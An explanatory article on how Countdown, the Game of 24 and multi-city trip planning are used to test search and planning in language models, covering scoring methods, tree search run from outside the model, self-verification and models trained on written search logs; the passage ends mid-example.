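# Countdown arithmetic and multi-city trip planning as tests of search and planning in language models

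## What these tests are and how they are scored

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player combines a handful of given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In trip planning, the task is to build an itinerary that meets several constraints. A traveler might have 14 days to visit Reykjavik for seven days, London for four and Bucharest for five, taking only direct flights, and need to be in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14 to meet a friend. A day of flying counts for both cities, so the 16 days of visits fit into 14. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) contains a longer version of this problem, with a list of the city pairs that have direct flights.

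Researchers give puzzles like these to language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, to find out whether they can search and plan. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose Countdown because the number of possibilities is small enough to analyze and because success depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge. Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, add that a generator (a program that produces puzzles) can keep making new instances, meaning concrete puzzles, indefinitely. This guards against contamination, the presence of test puzzles or their answers in a model's training data. Katz and colleagues consider travel planning too loosely defined to grade rigorously, though a trip with fixed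 cities, dates and flights is much more precisely defined than an open-ended request to plan a holiday.

These tests are scored by the percentage of puzzles solved. The question behind all of these experiments is what that percentage lets us infer about planning. A model can get a right answer by working through the possibilities, but also by making a lucky guess, by having seen the puzzle in training, or by writing a short program that someone then runs.

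### Two descriptions of one puzzle

A constraint satisfaction problem requires choosing values for a set of unknowns so that every stated rule holds at once. In Sudoku, for example, the unknowns are the empty cells, the allowed values are the digits 1 to 9, and the rules forbid repeats in any row, column or box. Countdown with four numbers is also a constraint satisfaction problem. Getting from four numbers to one takes three steps, and the unknowns at each step are which two numbers to combine and which operation to use. Each step may use only numbers still available, and the last result must equal the target. *Phase transition in the Countdown problem* (Lacasa and Luque, 2012) compares the game with the random constraint satisfaction problems that physicists study.

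Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal state. Katz and colleagues describe Countdown in this form. A state is the collection of numbers on the table. An action applies an operation to two of them and replaces them with the result. The goal is a state that contains only the target. The opening puzzle goes from {25, 30, 3, 4} to {5, 3, 4} to {8, 4} to {32}. In *PLANET*, a survey of planning tests, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also require the solver to reason about outcomes and work within constraints. They count both trip planning and the Game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers and a target that is always 24, as planning.

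Both descriptions work because a Countdown plan has a known length, one step fewer than there are numbers, so finding the plan amounts to filling in a fixed set of slots. A trip through a given list of cities also has a known length. The two descriptions suggest different methods, though. Planning forward starts with the given numbers, while someone filling slots can start from the target, notice that 32 is 8 × 4, and look for an 8.

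The rules of Countdown vary. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) describes the television game, which has run since 1972 in France and 1982 in Britain. Players combine six numbers from a pool of 24 to reach a target between 101 and 999, and get credit for the closest reachable number if the target is out of reach. Research versions often use four numbers. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) requires the player to use each number exactly once, while *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) allows each number to be used at most once and requires divisions to come out whole. In the opening puzzle, 25 + 3 + 4 also equals 32, but this answer is correct only under the second rule because it doesn't use the 30.

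### Searching the tree

Search means trying partial solutions in some order until one satisfies the goal. In Countdown, the possible moves form a search tree with the starting numbers at the top. Each state has one branch for every legal move, and each path ends when a single number is left.

Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another. Qin and colleagues print the log of a program working this way on 96, 11, 78 and 22 with a target of 16:

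- 96 − 78 = 18 leaves 11, 22 and 18.
- 22 − 11 = 11 leaves 18 and 11. The program tries 7 and 29, both wrong, and goes back up a level.
- 18 − 11 = 7 leaves 22 and 7. It tries 15 and 29, and goes back up again.
- 22 ÷ 11 = 2 leaves 18 and 2, which are one subtraction away from 16.

The steps back up are called backtracking, which means abandoning a partial solution that cannot succeed and returning to an earlier choice. Breadth-first search instead lists every possible first move, then every possible second move, before completing any solution, so it has to keep many partial solutions in memory.

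Either method goes faster with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that estimates how promising a partial solution is. A program can use it to explore promising states first or to prune (discard) unpromising ones. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses two simple heuristics for Countdown. The first measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the second measures how far the remaining numbers are from the target's factors.

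Heuristics can favor a move that leads to a dead end or reject one that leads to a solution. In the log above, one state has 11, 22 and 18 left, with 16 still the target. The adding-up rule ranks 22 − 18 = 4 first because 11 and 4 total 15, only one short, but 11 and 4 cannot make 16. The move that works, 22 ÷ 11 = 2, ranks second. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small model on search logs with an explicit marker for each step back, includes a sample with the opposite mistake. The numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The log starts with 6 × 75 = 450, abandons it, and then reaches the target with 10 × 50 − 75. But 450 could also have led to the target, since 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. A step back in a written search therefore does not prove that the abandoned branch had no solution.

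Lookahead means considering the later consequences of a step before committing to it. In the opening puzzle, a player who starts with 25 × 30 = 750 has lost, because 750, 3 and 4 cannot be combined to make 32. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a neater example, with the numbers 11, 14, 40 and 97 and a target of 19. The answer is (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11), and a model that writes it from left to right has to settle on dividing one difference by another before it writes the first symbol. Lookahead is much harder to observe than backtracking, because a model that backtracks writes down the bad step before correcting it, while a model that looks ahead avoids the step altogether.

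### Counting the paths

With four numbers there are 6 ways to pick a pair and 4 operations, so 24 first moves. Three numbers remain, which gives 3 pairs × 4 operations, or 12 second moves. The last pair allows 1 × 4. Multiplied together, 24 × 12 × 4 makes 1,152 paths from the top of the tree to the bottom. (Qin and colleagues call these paths in one place and nodes in another. Paths is right; with the starting state and the intermediate ones included, the tree has 1,465 nodes.)

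A fifth number adds a level of 10 × 4 = 40 moves at the top, which raises the total from 1,152 to 40 × 1,152 = 46,080. A sixth adds another level of 15 × 4 = 60 moves, and the total becomes 60 × 46,080 = 2,764,800. Alliot gives the general formula for *n* numbers as *n*! (*n* − 1)! 2^(*n*−1).

These totals depend on counting conventions. Alliot counts subtraction and division only with the larger number first, and the formula assumes that every division gives a whole number. If none did, only three operations would remain at each step. Katz and colleagues count both orders, which gives six possible results per pair.

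| Numbers | One order, all divisions legal | One order, no division legal | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,152 | 486 | 3,888 |
| 5 | 46,080 | 14,580 | 233,280 |
| 6 | 2,764,800 | 656,100 | 20,995,200 |

A conventional program can search these possibilities systematically in little time. Alliot's solver worked through all 13,243 possible draws of the television game in 160 seconds, about a hundredth of a second each, and in 26 seconds once it could recognize sets of numbers it had already explored. The search becomes too long much sooner for a language model that writes it out as text. The 2024 paper by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues uses only four numbers partly because a written search over five can run to 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

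The difficulty of an instance depends on the size of the search tree and on how many solutions the target has, which can be one or many.

### Three ways to score an answer

Checking an answer is easier than finding one. For the opening puzzle, it takes three short calculations and a check that each number appears once. Katz and colleagues classify the general game as NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds answers quickly for every instance as the count of numbers grows.

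Countdown is naturally scored with a checker, a program that decides whether a proposed answer obeys all the rules. The checker has to test more than the total, or it would accept answers like 16 + 16 that reach the target but break the rules. Qin and colleagues give each puzzle one point or none. Partial credit is possible but can overstate a model's ability. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) asks models to run a power grid and scores the share of constraints they satisfy. Most models score around 55 to 60 percent. On the smallest grid, one of them met every generator limit and nearly every voltage limit, but only 7.5 percent of the power-flow constraints, the ones that require calculation.

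Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if it equals one stored reference answer. Zheng and colleagues use it for trips. Their scoring program extracts the day, origin and destination of each flight from the model's text, and passes the plan only if all of them match the stored plan. They justify this by adding enough constraints to each trip that only one itinerary should work, so the method's reliability depends on that being true and on the model writing in the expected format. Exact matching would be wrong for Countdown because a puzzle can have several correct answers. For example, (30 + 3 − 25) × 4 and (30 − (25 − 3)) × 4 also make 32, but an exact match against the first answer would fail them. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) accepts any correct answer for this reason. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, likewise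 use exact matching for problems with a single answer and check answers against the rules for puzzles such as Sudoku.

The remaining option is to ask a language model whether the answer is right. Checking is easier than solving, but the model checks by generating text, so it can still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4, then a leading model, judge its own solutions to the Game of 24 and other puzzles and try again whenever it found fault. It rejected so many valid solutions that results mostly got worse. Results improved substantially when a program did the judging instead.

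GPT-4 is old now, and Lu and colleagues provide more recent results from 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measure what a judge adds as its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the share that the answering model gets right unaided. Models gain least from judging their own answers and most when the judge comes from a different model family. Stronger models tend to be too lenient when judging their own answers and those of models in the same family. Puzzles with explicit rules don't need a model as judge, because the checker makes no such errors.

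### Language models as players

A language model can answer a question directly or write intermediate steps first. These steps are called reasoning text, or chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a lot of it before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward when a checker accepts its attempt. Countdown suits this well, and Qin and colleagues reuse their scoring program to compute the reward.

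When a model writes out its reasoning, papers also differ in where they look for the answer. Nwadike and colleagues grade the expression at the end of the text. *Stream of Search* counts a puzzle as solved if a correct path appears in the written search, regardless of how many failed attempts come before it.

A model normally samples its answer, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same puzzle can get a different answer each time. Best-of-*n* scoring draws *n* independent answers and counts the puzzle as solved if any of them is right. This requires a fast and reliable checker, and it raises scores a great deal. When Katz and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for immediate answers to a set of Game of 24 puzzles, about 10 percent of its attempts were right, but it solved 38 percent of the puzzles at least once in five tries. If every try had an independent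 10 percent chance of success, that figure would be 41 percent.

Random guessing can solve some puzzles under best-of-64 scoring. At least three of the 1,152 paths in the opening puzzle end at 32, so 64 random draws would hit one of them about 15 percent of the time. A best-of-64 score on puzzles like that one should therefore be compared with 15 percent rather than zero.

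## The Game of 24 and tree search run from outside the model

The Game of 24 became a common test of search after *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used it to test GPT-4. Yao and colleagues were concerned that a language model, which writes one token at a time from left to right, can do badly when an early choice decides whether a solution is still possible. They took their puzzles from 4nums.com, which ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them, and used those ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard for people. An answer is correct if it uses each of the four numbers exactly once and equals 24.

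Several later papers use the same 100 puzzles, so their scores are roughly comparable. However, the puzzles have been online for years and may have appeared in the models' training data. Scores drop on newly generated four-number puzzles, as a later section explains.

### One puzzle, step by step

Tree of Thoughts splits the work between the model and an ordinary program. The program stores the search tree and prompts the model either to propose next steps from the remaining numbers or to rate whether a set of remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for every state, keeps the five best-rated states and prompts the model for next steps from each. This is breadth-first search limited to five states per level.

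Yao and colleagues use the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 as an example. A run could go like this:

- **Round 1.** The model proposes 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 6, 9 and 13) and 4 + 9 = 13 (leaving 10, 13 and 13), among others. The last of these is a dead end, because 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. If the model rates it "impossible", the program drops it.
- **Round 2.** From 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. Two numbers are easy to rate, since there are only a few ways to combine them.
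- **Round 3.** The model proposes 4 × 6 = 24, and the full answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The ratings add lookahead. To rate 10, 13 and 13, the model tries a few combinations and gets results that are too large or too small. A model that writes a single solution from left to right does not make this check after writing 4 + 9.

### What GPT-4 scored

Yao and colleagues compared this method with several simpler ways of using GPT-4 on the same puzzles:

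| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One answer with reasoning text | 4.0% |
| Most common of 100 answers with reasoning text | 9.0% |
| Up to 10 revisions, with a checker reporting mistakes | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 answers with reasoning text | 49% |
| Tree search keeping one state per level | 45% |
| Tree search keeping five states per level | 74% |

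Writing out reasoning did not help by itself. In about 60 percent of the written solutions, the first step made 24 unreachable. Tree search that kept only one state per level solved 45 percent of the puzzles, so more than half of the gain came from rating the options before committing to one. Keeping five states per level instead of one added the other 29 points.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that the method needs far more computation than a single answer because it explores the possible steps systematically. Yao and colleagues report that it costs 74 cents per puzzle, compared with 47 cents for 100 answers with reasoning text and 13 cents for 100 direct answers. The fairest comparison for the method's 74 percent success rate is therefore the 49 percent achieved by 100 attempts with reasoning text, rather than the 4 percent of a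 single attempt.

### Whose search is it?

A program outside GPT-4 ran this search and decided which states to keep. GPT-4 served as the heuristic, suggesting moves and estimating which ones were promising, and was never given the whole tree. The program did not backtrack, because it never returned to a state it had dropped from the best five. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search instead, and the program returned to an earlier state when the model rated the current one as hopeless. The 74 percent on the Game of 24 and the crossword scores therefore measure the model and the search program together.

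Yao and colleagues tested the effects of proposing and rating moves separately by giving one or both jobs to GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. With GPT-3.5 doing both, the method solved 19 percent of games. It solved 64 percent when GPT-4 proposed moves and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31 percent when the roles were swapped. Proposing moves was the bottleneck, which is odd for this game, because a few lines of code can list every legal move without a mistake.

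The search problem is also small, with only 1,152 paths per puzzle. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) applies a technique from classical planning that discards any state containing no new combination of facts, and finds that it could discard an average of 88.2 percent of the states in a Game of 24 puzzle. The Thought of Search approach, covered in a later section, asks the model to write the code for the search.

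### When the model judges its own answers

Tree of Thoughts relies on the model's own judgment of partial solutions. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4's judgment of complete solutions on the same 100 puzzles. Each time GPT-4 rejected its own answer, the next prompt included all its answers and criticisms so far. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted an answer or after 15 rounds.

A single answer was right 5 percent of the time, and the loop lowered this to 3 percent. Stechly and colleagues then tested GPT-4 as a judge on 4,100 proposed answers. It judged about 87 percent of them correctly, but it accepted 10.4 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 20.7 percent of the right ones. At those rates, if five of 100 first attempts were right, it would accept about four right answers and ten wrong ones, so most of the answers it approved would be wrong. Sometimes it correctly calculated that an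 expression equals 24 and still rejected it.

Results varied across the other tasks. In graph coloring, where neighboring points must get different colors, GPT-4 rejected 96 percent of correct solutions and its score fell from 16 to 2 percent. In Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, GPT-4's score rose from 40 to 55 percent when it judged its own plans.

Replacing the judge with a checker helped on every task. On the Game of 24, the score rose to 36 percent when the checker reported only that an answer was wrong, and to 38 percent when it also gave the value of the expression. Stechly and colleagues then removed the feedback, sending the same prompt repeatedly and letting the checker pick out any correct answer. This solved 28 percent of the puzzles in 15 tries and 42 percent in 25. With only 100 puzzles, the gap between 28 and 38 percent is weak evidence that the feedback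 was useful. Most of the improvement came from having more guesses and a reliable way to recognize a correct one.

The 42 percent also matters for interpreting the tree search results, because it took only 25 direct queries, while Yao and colleagues got 33 percent from 100 direct answers to the same puzzles. Something besides the number of tries evidently differed, such as the prompt, the version of GPT-4 or the randomness of the sampling. Whatever the cause, how much tree search adds depends heavily on how well the simple baseline does. The comparison does hide one advantage of tree search, which is that the model's own ratings guide it, while repeated guessing is of little use without a checker to pick out the right answer.

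### Letting the model decide when to turn back

*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) moved one more decision, when to backtrack, from the program to the model. At each state, the program lists the legal moves and the model scores each one between 0 and 1. The program carries out the highest-scoring move and stores the others in a queue, ordered by score. Before the next move, the model chooses whether to continue from the current state or abandon it. If it abandons the state, the program takes the highest-scoring move from the queue, wherever in the tree that move belongs. The program still does the arithmetic and checks whether the puzzle is solved.

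Herr and colleagues tested this on Countdown with three, five and seven numbers and targets between 10 and 100. By the count in the previous section, the trees have 48, 46,080 and about 232 million paths. The comparison included Tree of Thoughts and two other searches run by a program, best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search. Best-first search always continues from the highest-rated state found so far. Monte Carlo tree search balances highly rated states against ones it has rarely visited, using a constant the researcher has to set. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model run at its low effort setting.

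| Model | Search method | 3 numbers | 5 numbers | 7 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | 82% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Best-first | 100% | 49% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Monte Carlo | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | LLM-First Search | 100% | 63% | 47% |
| o3-mini | Best-first | not run | 53% | 13% |
| o3-mini | Monte Carlo | not run | 69% | 41% |
| o3-mini | LLM-First Search | not run | 71% | 79% |

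Tree of Thoughts does worst because it cannot return to a state it has dropped. Even with three numbers, which allow only 12 first moves, keeping the best five lost the solution in 18 percent of runs.

The differences between the other methods are less certain because there were few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 19 puzzles played five times each, and only nine puzzles in some cells, so a single puzzle accounts for at least five percentage points. With o3-mini and five numbers, the 95 percent confidence intervals for LLM-First Search and Monte Carlo search both run from roughly 48 to 92 percent, so the results don't show which method is better. With seven numbers, the gap between 79 and 41 percent amounts to about seven puzzles and is more convincing.

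Surprisingly, o3-mini did better with seven numbers than with five. This may be because seven numbers offer many more ways to reach a small target, so a larger search tree doesn't necessarily make the puzzle harder.

The settings of the outside program can matter as much as the model. Herr and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo search with GPT-4o on 4×4 Sudokus. It solved all of them with the exploration constant at 0.5 but only 2 percent at 1.0. The main practical argument for letting the model direct the search is that it removes this constant. These searches also use many tokens. Monte Carlo search with GPT-4o averaged more than 800,000 per seven-number puzzle.

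### Newer models on the Game of 24

Better models still needed outside search to solve most Game of 24 puzzles until they began to write long reasoning text. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the puzzles with ordinary reasoning text and 88 percent with Tree of Thoughts, while GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, went from 4 to 74 percent. GPT-4o gained more from the search because it made better proposals and ratings.

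Refined versions of the outside search have since left little room for improvement. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports solving all 95 puzzles in its set by working forward from the given numbers and backward from 24. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) aims to use fewer tokens and reaches 81 percent with about 15,300, counting a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeds. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2 percent of a different collection of puzzles with little more than one prompt per puzzle. That figure comes from a single run and is hard to compare with the others because the puzzles differ.

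Other researchers have tried to get the benefit of search without the outside program. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts examples of a worked search into a single prompt, so that the model writes out its own search in one response. This took fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts, but the model made a new kind of mistake, in which it found a solution, failed to notice and kept searching.

Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason through Learning and Forgetting*, used training instead. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a small open model, solved 6 percent of the 100 puzzles unaided and 28 percent with Tree of Thoughts, which took about 65 times the computing time. They then trained it on Countdown solutions, many of them from ordinary depth-first and breadth-first search programs, and left out every puzzle with a target of 24. The trained model solved 42 percent of the Game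 of 24 puzzles in one attempt with no outside search. Each training example was a single path from the starting numbers to a final result, without backtracking, and training made failed paths less likely. The model probably learned to choose better moves rather than to backtrack.

Reasoning models, by contrast, try and abandon possibilities in their own text. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73 percent of an easier set of Game of 24 puzzles and 27 percent of a harder one. It made no arithmetic mistakes. When it failed, it usually concluded wrongly that the puzzle had no solution. Newer reasoning models did little better on the harder set in March 2025, and some got stuck in very long reasoning before giving up.

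By September 2025 the best score on harder puzzles was much higher. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86 percent of an easier set and 65 percent of a harder one, o3 solved 85 and 22 percent, and DeepSeek R1 solved 62 and 32 percent. A test with only easy puzzles would have missed the 43-point difference between Gemini and o3 on the harder set. All three reasoning models are now at least a generation old, so these scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

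A model that considers only whole numbers can wrongly decide that a Game of 24 puzzle is impossible. *ARBOR* (2026), which uses the game to study long reasoning text, lets its models answer that there is no solution. The worked example in its prompt is 3, 3, 8, 8, whose answer is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The steps go through 8/3 and 1/3, so a search limited to whole numbers would not find this answer. Under the rules that Herr and colleagues use for Countdown, where every division must come out whole, "no solution" would be correct.

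## Teaching a small model to write out its search on Countdown

In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, whereas the methods in the last section mostly put a search program around an already trained model. Most training text shows only the finished solution to a problem and leaves out the failed attempts, so a model trained on it rarely sees anyone recover from a mistake. As a result, one bad step early in an answer tends to spoil everything after it.

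### A search written as one string

Gandhi and colleagues use a small set of standard statements to write a branching search tree as a single string, which a language model can generate from left to right. These statements give the current state, the operation to try, the resulting numbers, whether a final number equals the target, and which state to move to next. Each state has a label for its place in the tree, so #0,1 is the second branch below the starting state #0. The search backtracks by returning to an earlier label.

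Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, give an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10:

- The search tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. The target has already appeared, but the 3 is still unused. 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 both miss, so the search returns to the start.
- It tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, and the search returns to the start again.
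- It tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5, and 5 + 5 = 10 reaches the target.

Each of these steps takes a few lines of text. The prompt is a single line with the target and the numbers, and the model writes the rest. A clean solution to the same puzzle would contain only 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

After every move, the text repeats the target, the remaining numbers and the operations used to get there, so the model can read its position from a nearby line instead of working it out from the whole history. But the repetition makes the text long.

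Gandhi and colleagues left the heuristic scores and pruning decisions out of the text. The text shows which branch the search took next but not why, so the model has to learn its own estimate of how promising each branch is. They expected that further training could then improve this estimate, which would not be possible with a fixed formula written into the text.

### The training data

Each puzzle has four numbers and a target from 10 to 100, and a tenth of the targets were held out for testing. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, which was too few for searches over five numbers.

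Ordinary programs wrote the searches, using 12 strategies. One way of searching was depth-first, and five were breadth-first, keeping only the best one, two, three, four or five branches from each state. Each of these six ran with two different heuristics. For remaining numbers *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, a target *T* and the factors *f* of the target, the paper defines them as follows:

- **Sum heuristic:** |*T* − (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)|
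- **Multiply heuristic:** the smallest value of |*f* − (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)| over all the factors *f*

A lower score is better, and the depth-first program skips any state that scores above the target.

The program seems to have used different formulas from the published ones. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024), which reused the original code, describes the sum heuristic as |*T* − *n*₁| + … + |*T* − *n*ₖ|, the total distance of the numbers from the target, and the multiply heuristic as the total of each number's distance from the nearest factor. The search on the small puzzle above fits this description. Its first moves leave {3, 10}, {5, 6} and {5, 5}, which score 7, 9 and 10, and the search tried them in that order. By the published formula they would score 3, 1 and 0, and the search would have gone straight to the solution. This doesn't undermine the comparison between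 the two models in the main experiment, because both trained on the same puzzles, but anyone rebuilding the data from the published formulas would get different searches.

The data contain 500,000 searches, one per puzzle, and 285,501 of them (57.1 percent) reach the target. Every puzzle has a solution, so the rest fail because the heuristic discarded the branches that led to a solution.

### Searches against clean solutions

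Gandhi and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 250 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards. One copy trained on the 500,000 searches and the other on a clean solution to each of the same puzzles, for the same number of steps. Neither had trained on any other text, so both also had to learn arithmetic from the puzzles.

On 10,000 new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 percent, compared with 25.73 percent for the model trained on clean solutions. The search model did better even though more than 200,000 of its training examples ended in failure. It also solved 49 percent of puzzles with targets it had never seen.

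The clean-solution model needs lookahead because it has to choose its first move, out of as many as 24, without trying any of them. The search model can try a move and see what happens. Its successful searches visited 75 states on average, so it wrote far more text per puzzle, and it got credit for a correct path anywhere in that text. The two models therefore did not have equal computing budgets, and a later comparison at equal budgets by Qin and colleagues, covered in the next section, qualifies the result.

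The search model also did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but the programs had an easier job. They calculate the result of every move exactly, while the model has to write out each result itself. It made about 2.2 arithmetic mistakes per search, but could still solve half of its puzzles because a mistake on one branch ruins only that branch. It moved to a state that didn't exist in the tree less than once per 100 searches.

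Moon and colleagues found errors in the original code, one of which affected the clean solutions. When a puzzle contained the same number twice, the program removed both copies after using one. For example, in a puzzle with 28, 23, 28 and 14, multiplying 28 by 23 left only 14 and 644. If every number from 1 to 99 were equally likely, about 6 percent of puzzles would contain a repeat, so this error is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap.

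Moon and colleagues also retrained the search model on corrected data and got 53.5 percent. Switching from the GPT-Neo design to the similar GPT-2 design at the same size raised this to 57.5 percent. Differences of a few points between papers that use this setup can therefore come from technical choices unrelated to search.

A bigger model doesn't necessarily search better. Zhang and colleagues trained 54 models on searches in this format, with sizes from about 25 million to almost 500 million parameters. The models scored roughly 42 to 54 percent. Among those with 12 layers, roughly quadrupling the size changed the best score on one test set from 53.2 to 53.0 percent. Each model could write at most 512 tokens. Within that limit, the programs' own searches solved 46 to 49 percent of the puzzles, and most of the models scored higher.

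Those averages also combine very different results. Two of the models solved about 80 percent of puzzles with three numbers but only 10 to 20 percent of those with four. Gandhi and colleagues' model, which could write up to 4,096 tokens, solved half of its four-number puzzles. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the length limit probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Which strategy does the model follow?

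To find out whether the model was copying one of the 12 strategies, Gandhi and colleagues ran the model and each strategy on the same puzzles and compared the states they visited. They measured overlap as the number of states that appeared in both searches divided by the number in the longer one. The overlap was highest (0.57) with depth-first search using the sum heuristic and lowest (0.27) with breadth-first search using the same heuristic and keeping five branches. They also compared which puzzles each strategy solved and found a similar pattern. They concluded that the model did not rely mainly on any one strategy.

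This measure has two weaknesses. If one search visits 20 states and another visits those 20 plus 60 more, their overlap is only 0.25, so searches of different lengths look dissimilar even when one contains the other. The measure also can't distinguish a model that blends the 12 strategies in the training data into something new from one that picks a strategy at random for each puzzle and copies it faithfully. Either model could have a moderate overlap with several strategies and a high overlap with none, so the results fit both explanations equally well.

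Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that depth-first searches are easier to learn from than breadth-first ones. Models trained only on depth-first searches averaged 51 to 52 percent, while those trained only on breadth-first searches averaged 45 to 47 percent. The reason may be that breadth-first searches list many states before finishing any solution, which is a disadvantage with a limit of 512 tokens.

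Nwadike and colleagues tested whether their model internally represents which branches are dead ends, even though the text never includes the heuristic scores. The model has only 3 million parameters and writes searches over six numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from its internal activity whether the current state could still reach the target and whether the final answer would be right. Both predictions were well above chance. For the final answer, accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect rose to about 0.94 by the end of the search. That late score is less impressive because by then you can usually tell from the text whether the search has succeeded, but the probes also did better than chance early on.

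The researchers then tried to improve the model's searches by pushing its internal activity in the direction associated with success. This did not help consistently, even when they chose the direction to make correct answers more likely. The model's internal activity evidently contains information about whether its search is heading toward a solution, but they didn't find a way to use it to improve the search.

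### Learning from its own searches

Imitating search programs can teach a model to search, but it doesn't reward the model for searching better than those programs do. Gandhi and colleagues therefore continued training with two methods that reward success.

In the Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR), the model attempts puzzles from the training set, with some randomness so that its searches vary. A checker collects 100,000 successful searches, and the original model trains on them. The improved model then produces the next batch. Gandhi and colleagues repeated this three times.

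Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA) is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a search according to its correctness and length. A second copy of the model learns to predict how much reward a partial search will earn. The method also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Whenever progress stopped, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model, which allowed further improvement.

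| Model | Solved, familiar targets | Solved, new targets | States visited per successful search | Arithmetic mistakes per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on searches | 51.3% | 49.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| With STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 66 | 1.9 |
| With APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 65 | 0.7 |

On familiar targets, shown in the last two columns, the gains are 4.3 points for STaR and 5.3 for APA, which the paper describes as about 5 and 6. Moon and colleagues gained roughly as much by changing the model's design. The efficiency gains are clearer. Both improved models visited fewer states before finding a solution, and APA made about 70 percent fewer arithmetic mistakes. STaR made some rarer mistakes more often, such as moving to a state that did not exist.

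Gandhi and colleagues also tested the improved models on two sets of 10,000 puzzles that the programs had failed to solve. One set contained training puzzles whose recorded search had failed, and the models solved about 36 percent of them. However, the programs had tried only one of the 12 strategies on each of these puzzles, so another strategy might have solved it easily.

The other set contained only puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve, and the models solved about 4 percent of them. This is better evidence that the models could go beyond what they had copied. But the strategies fail on these puzzles because they discard the wrong branches to keep their searches short, and a model that departs from the heuristics, even by accident, will sometimes keep a branch that the programs dropped. The models could therefore have solved these puzzles without a new search method, although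 Gandhi and colleagues raise the possibility that they found one. They point out that both improved models visited more of the states favored by the multiply heuristic, and that the APA model's searches resembled the programs' less than before.

### Guiding the search with known solutions

STaR keeps only successful searches, so the model gets no new examples for the puzzles it cannot solve. The programs that generate Countdown puzzles also produce a solution to each one, and Moon, Park and Song looked for a way to use those solutions without returning to training on clean answers.

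They first gave the model part of a solution as a hint. Given the first of the three steps, the search model solved 73 percent of its training puzzles, and given two, it solved 92 percent. But these searches would make poor training examples because they go straight to the right branch, which the model would rarely do on its own. Training on text to which the model assigns very low probability can change it a great deal and damage what it has already learned.

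Their method instead edits a search that the model wrote itself. Take the numbers 84, 2, 14 and 15 with a target of 26, which has the solution 84 − 2 × (14 + 15):

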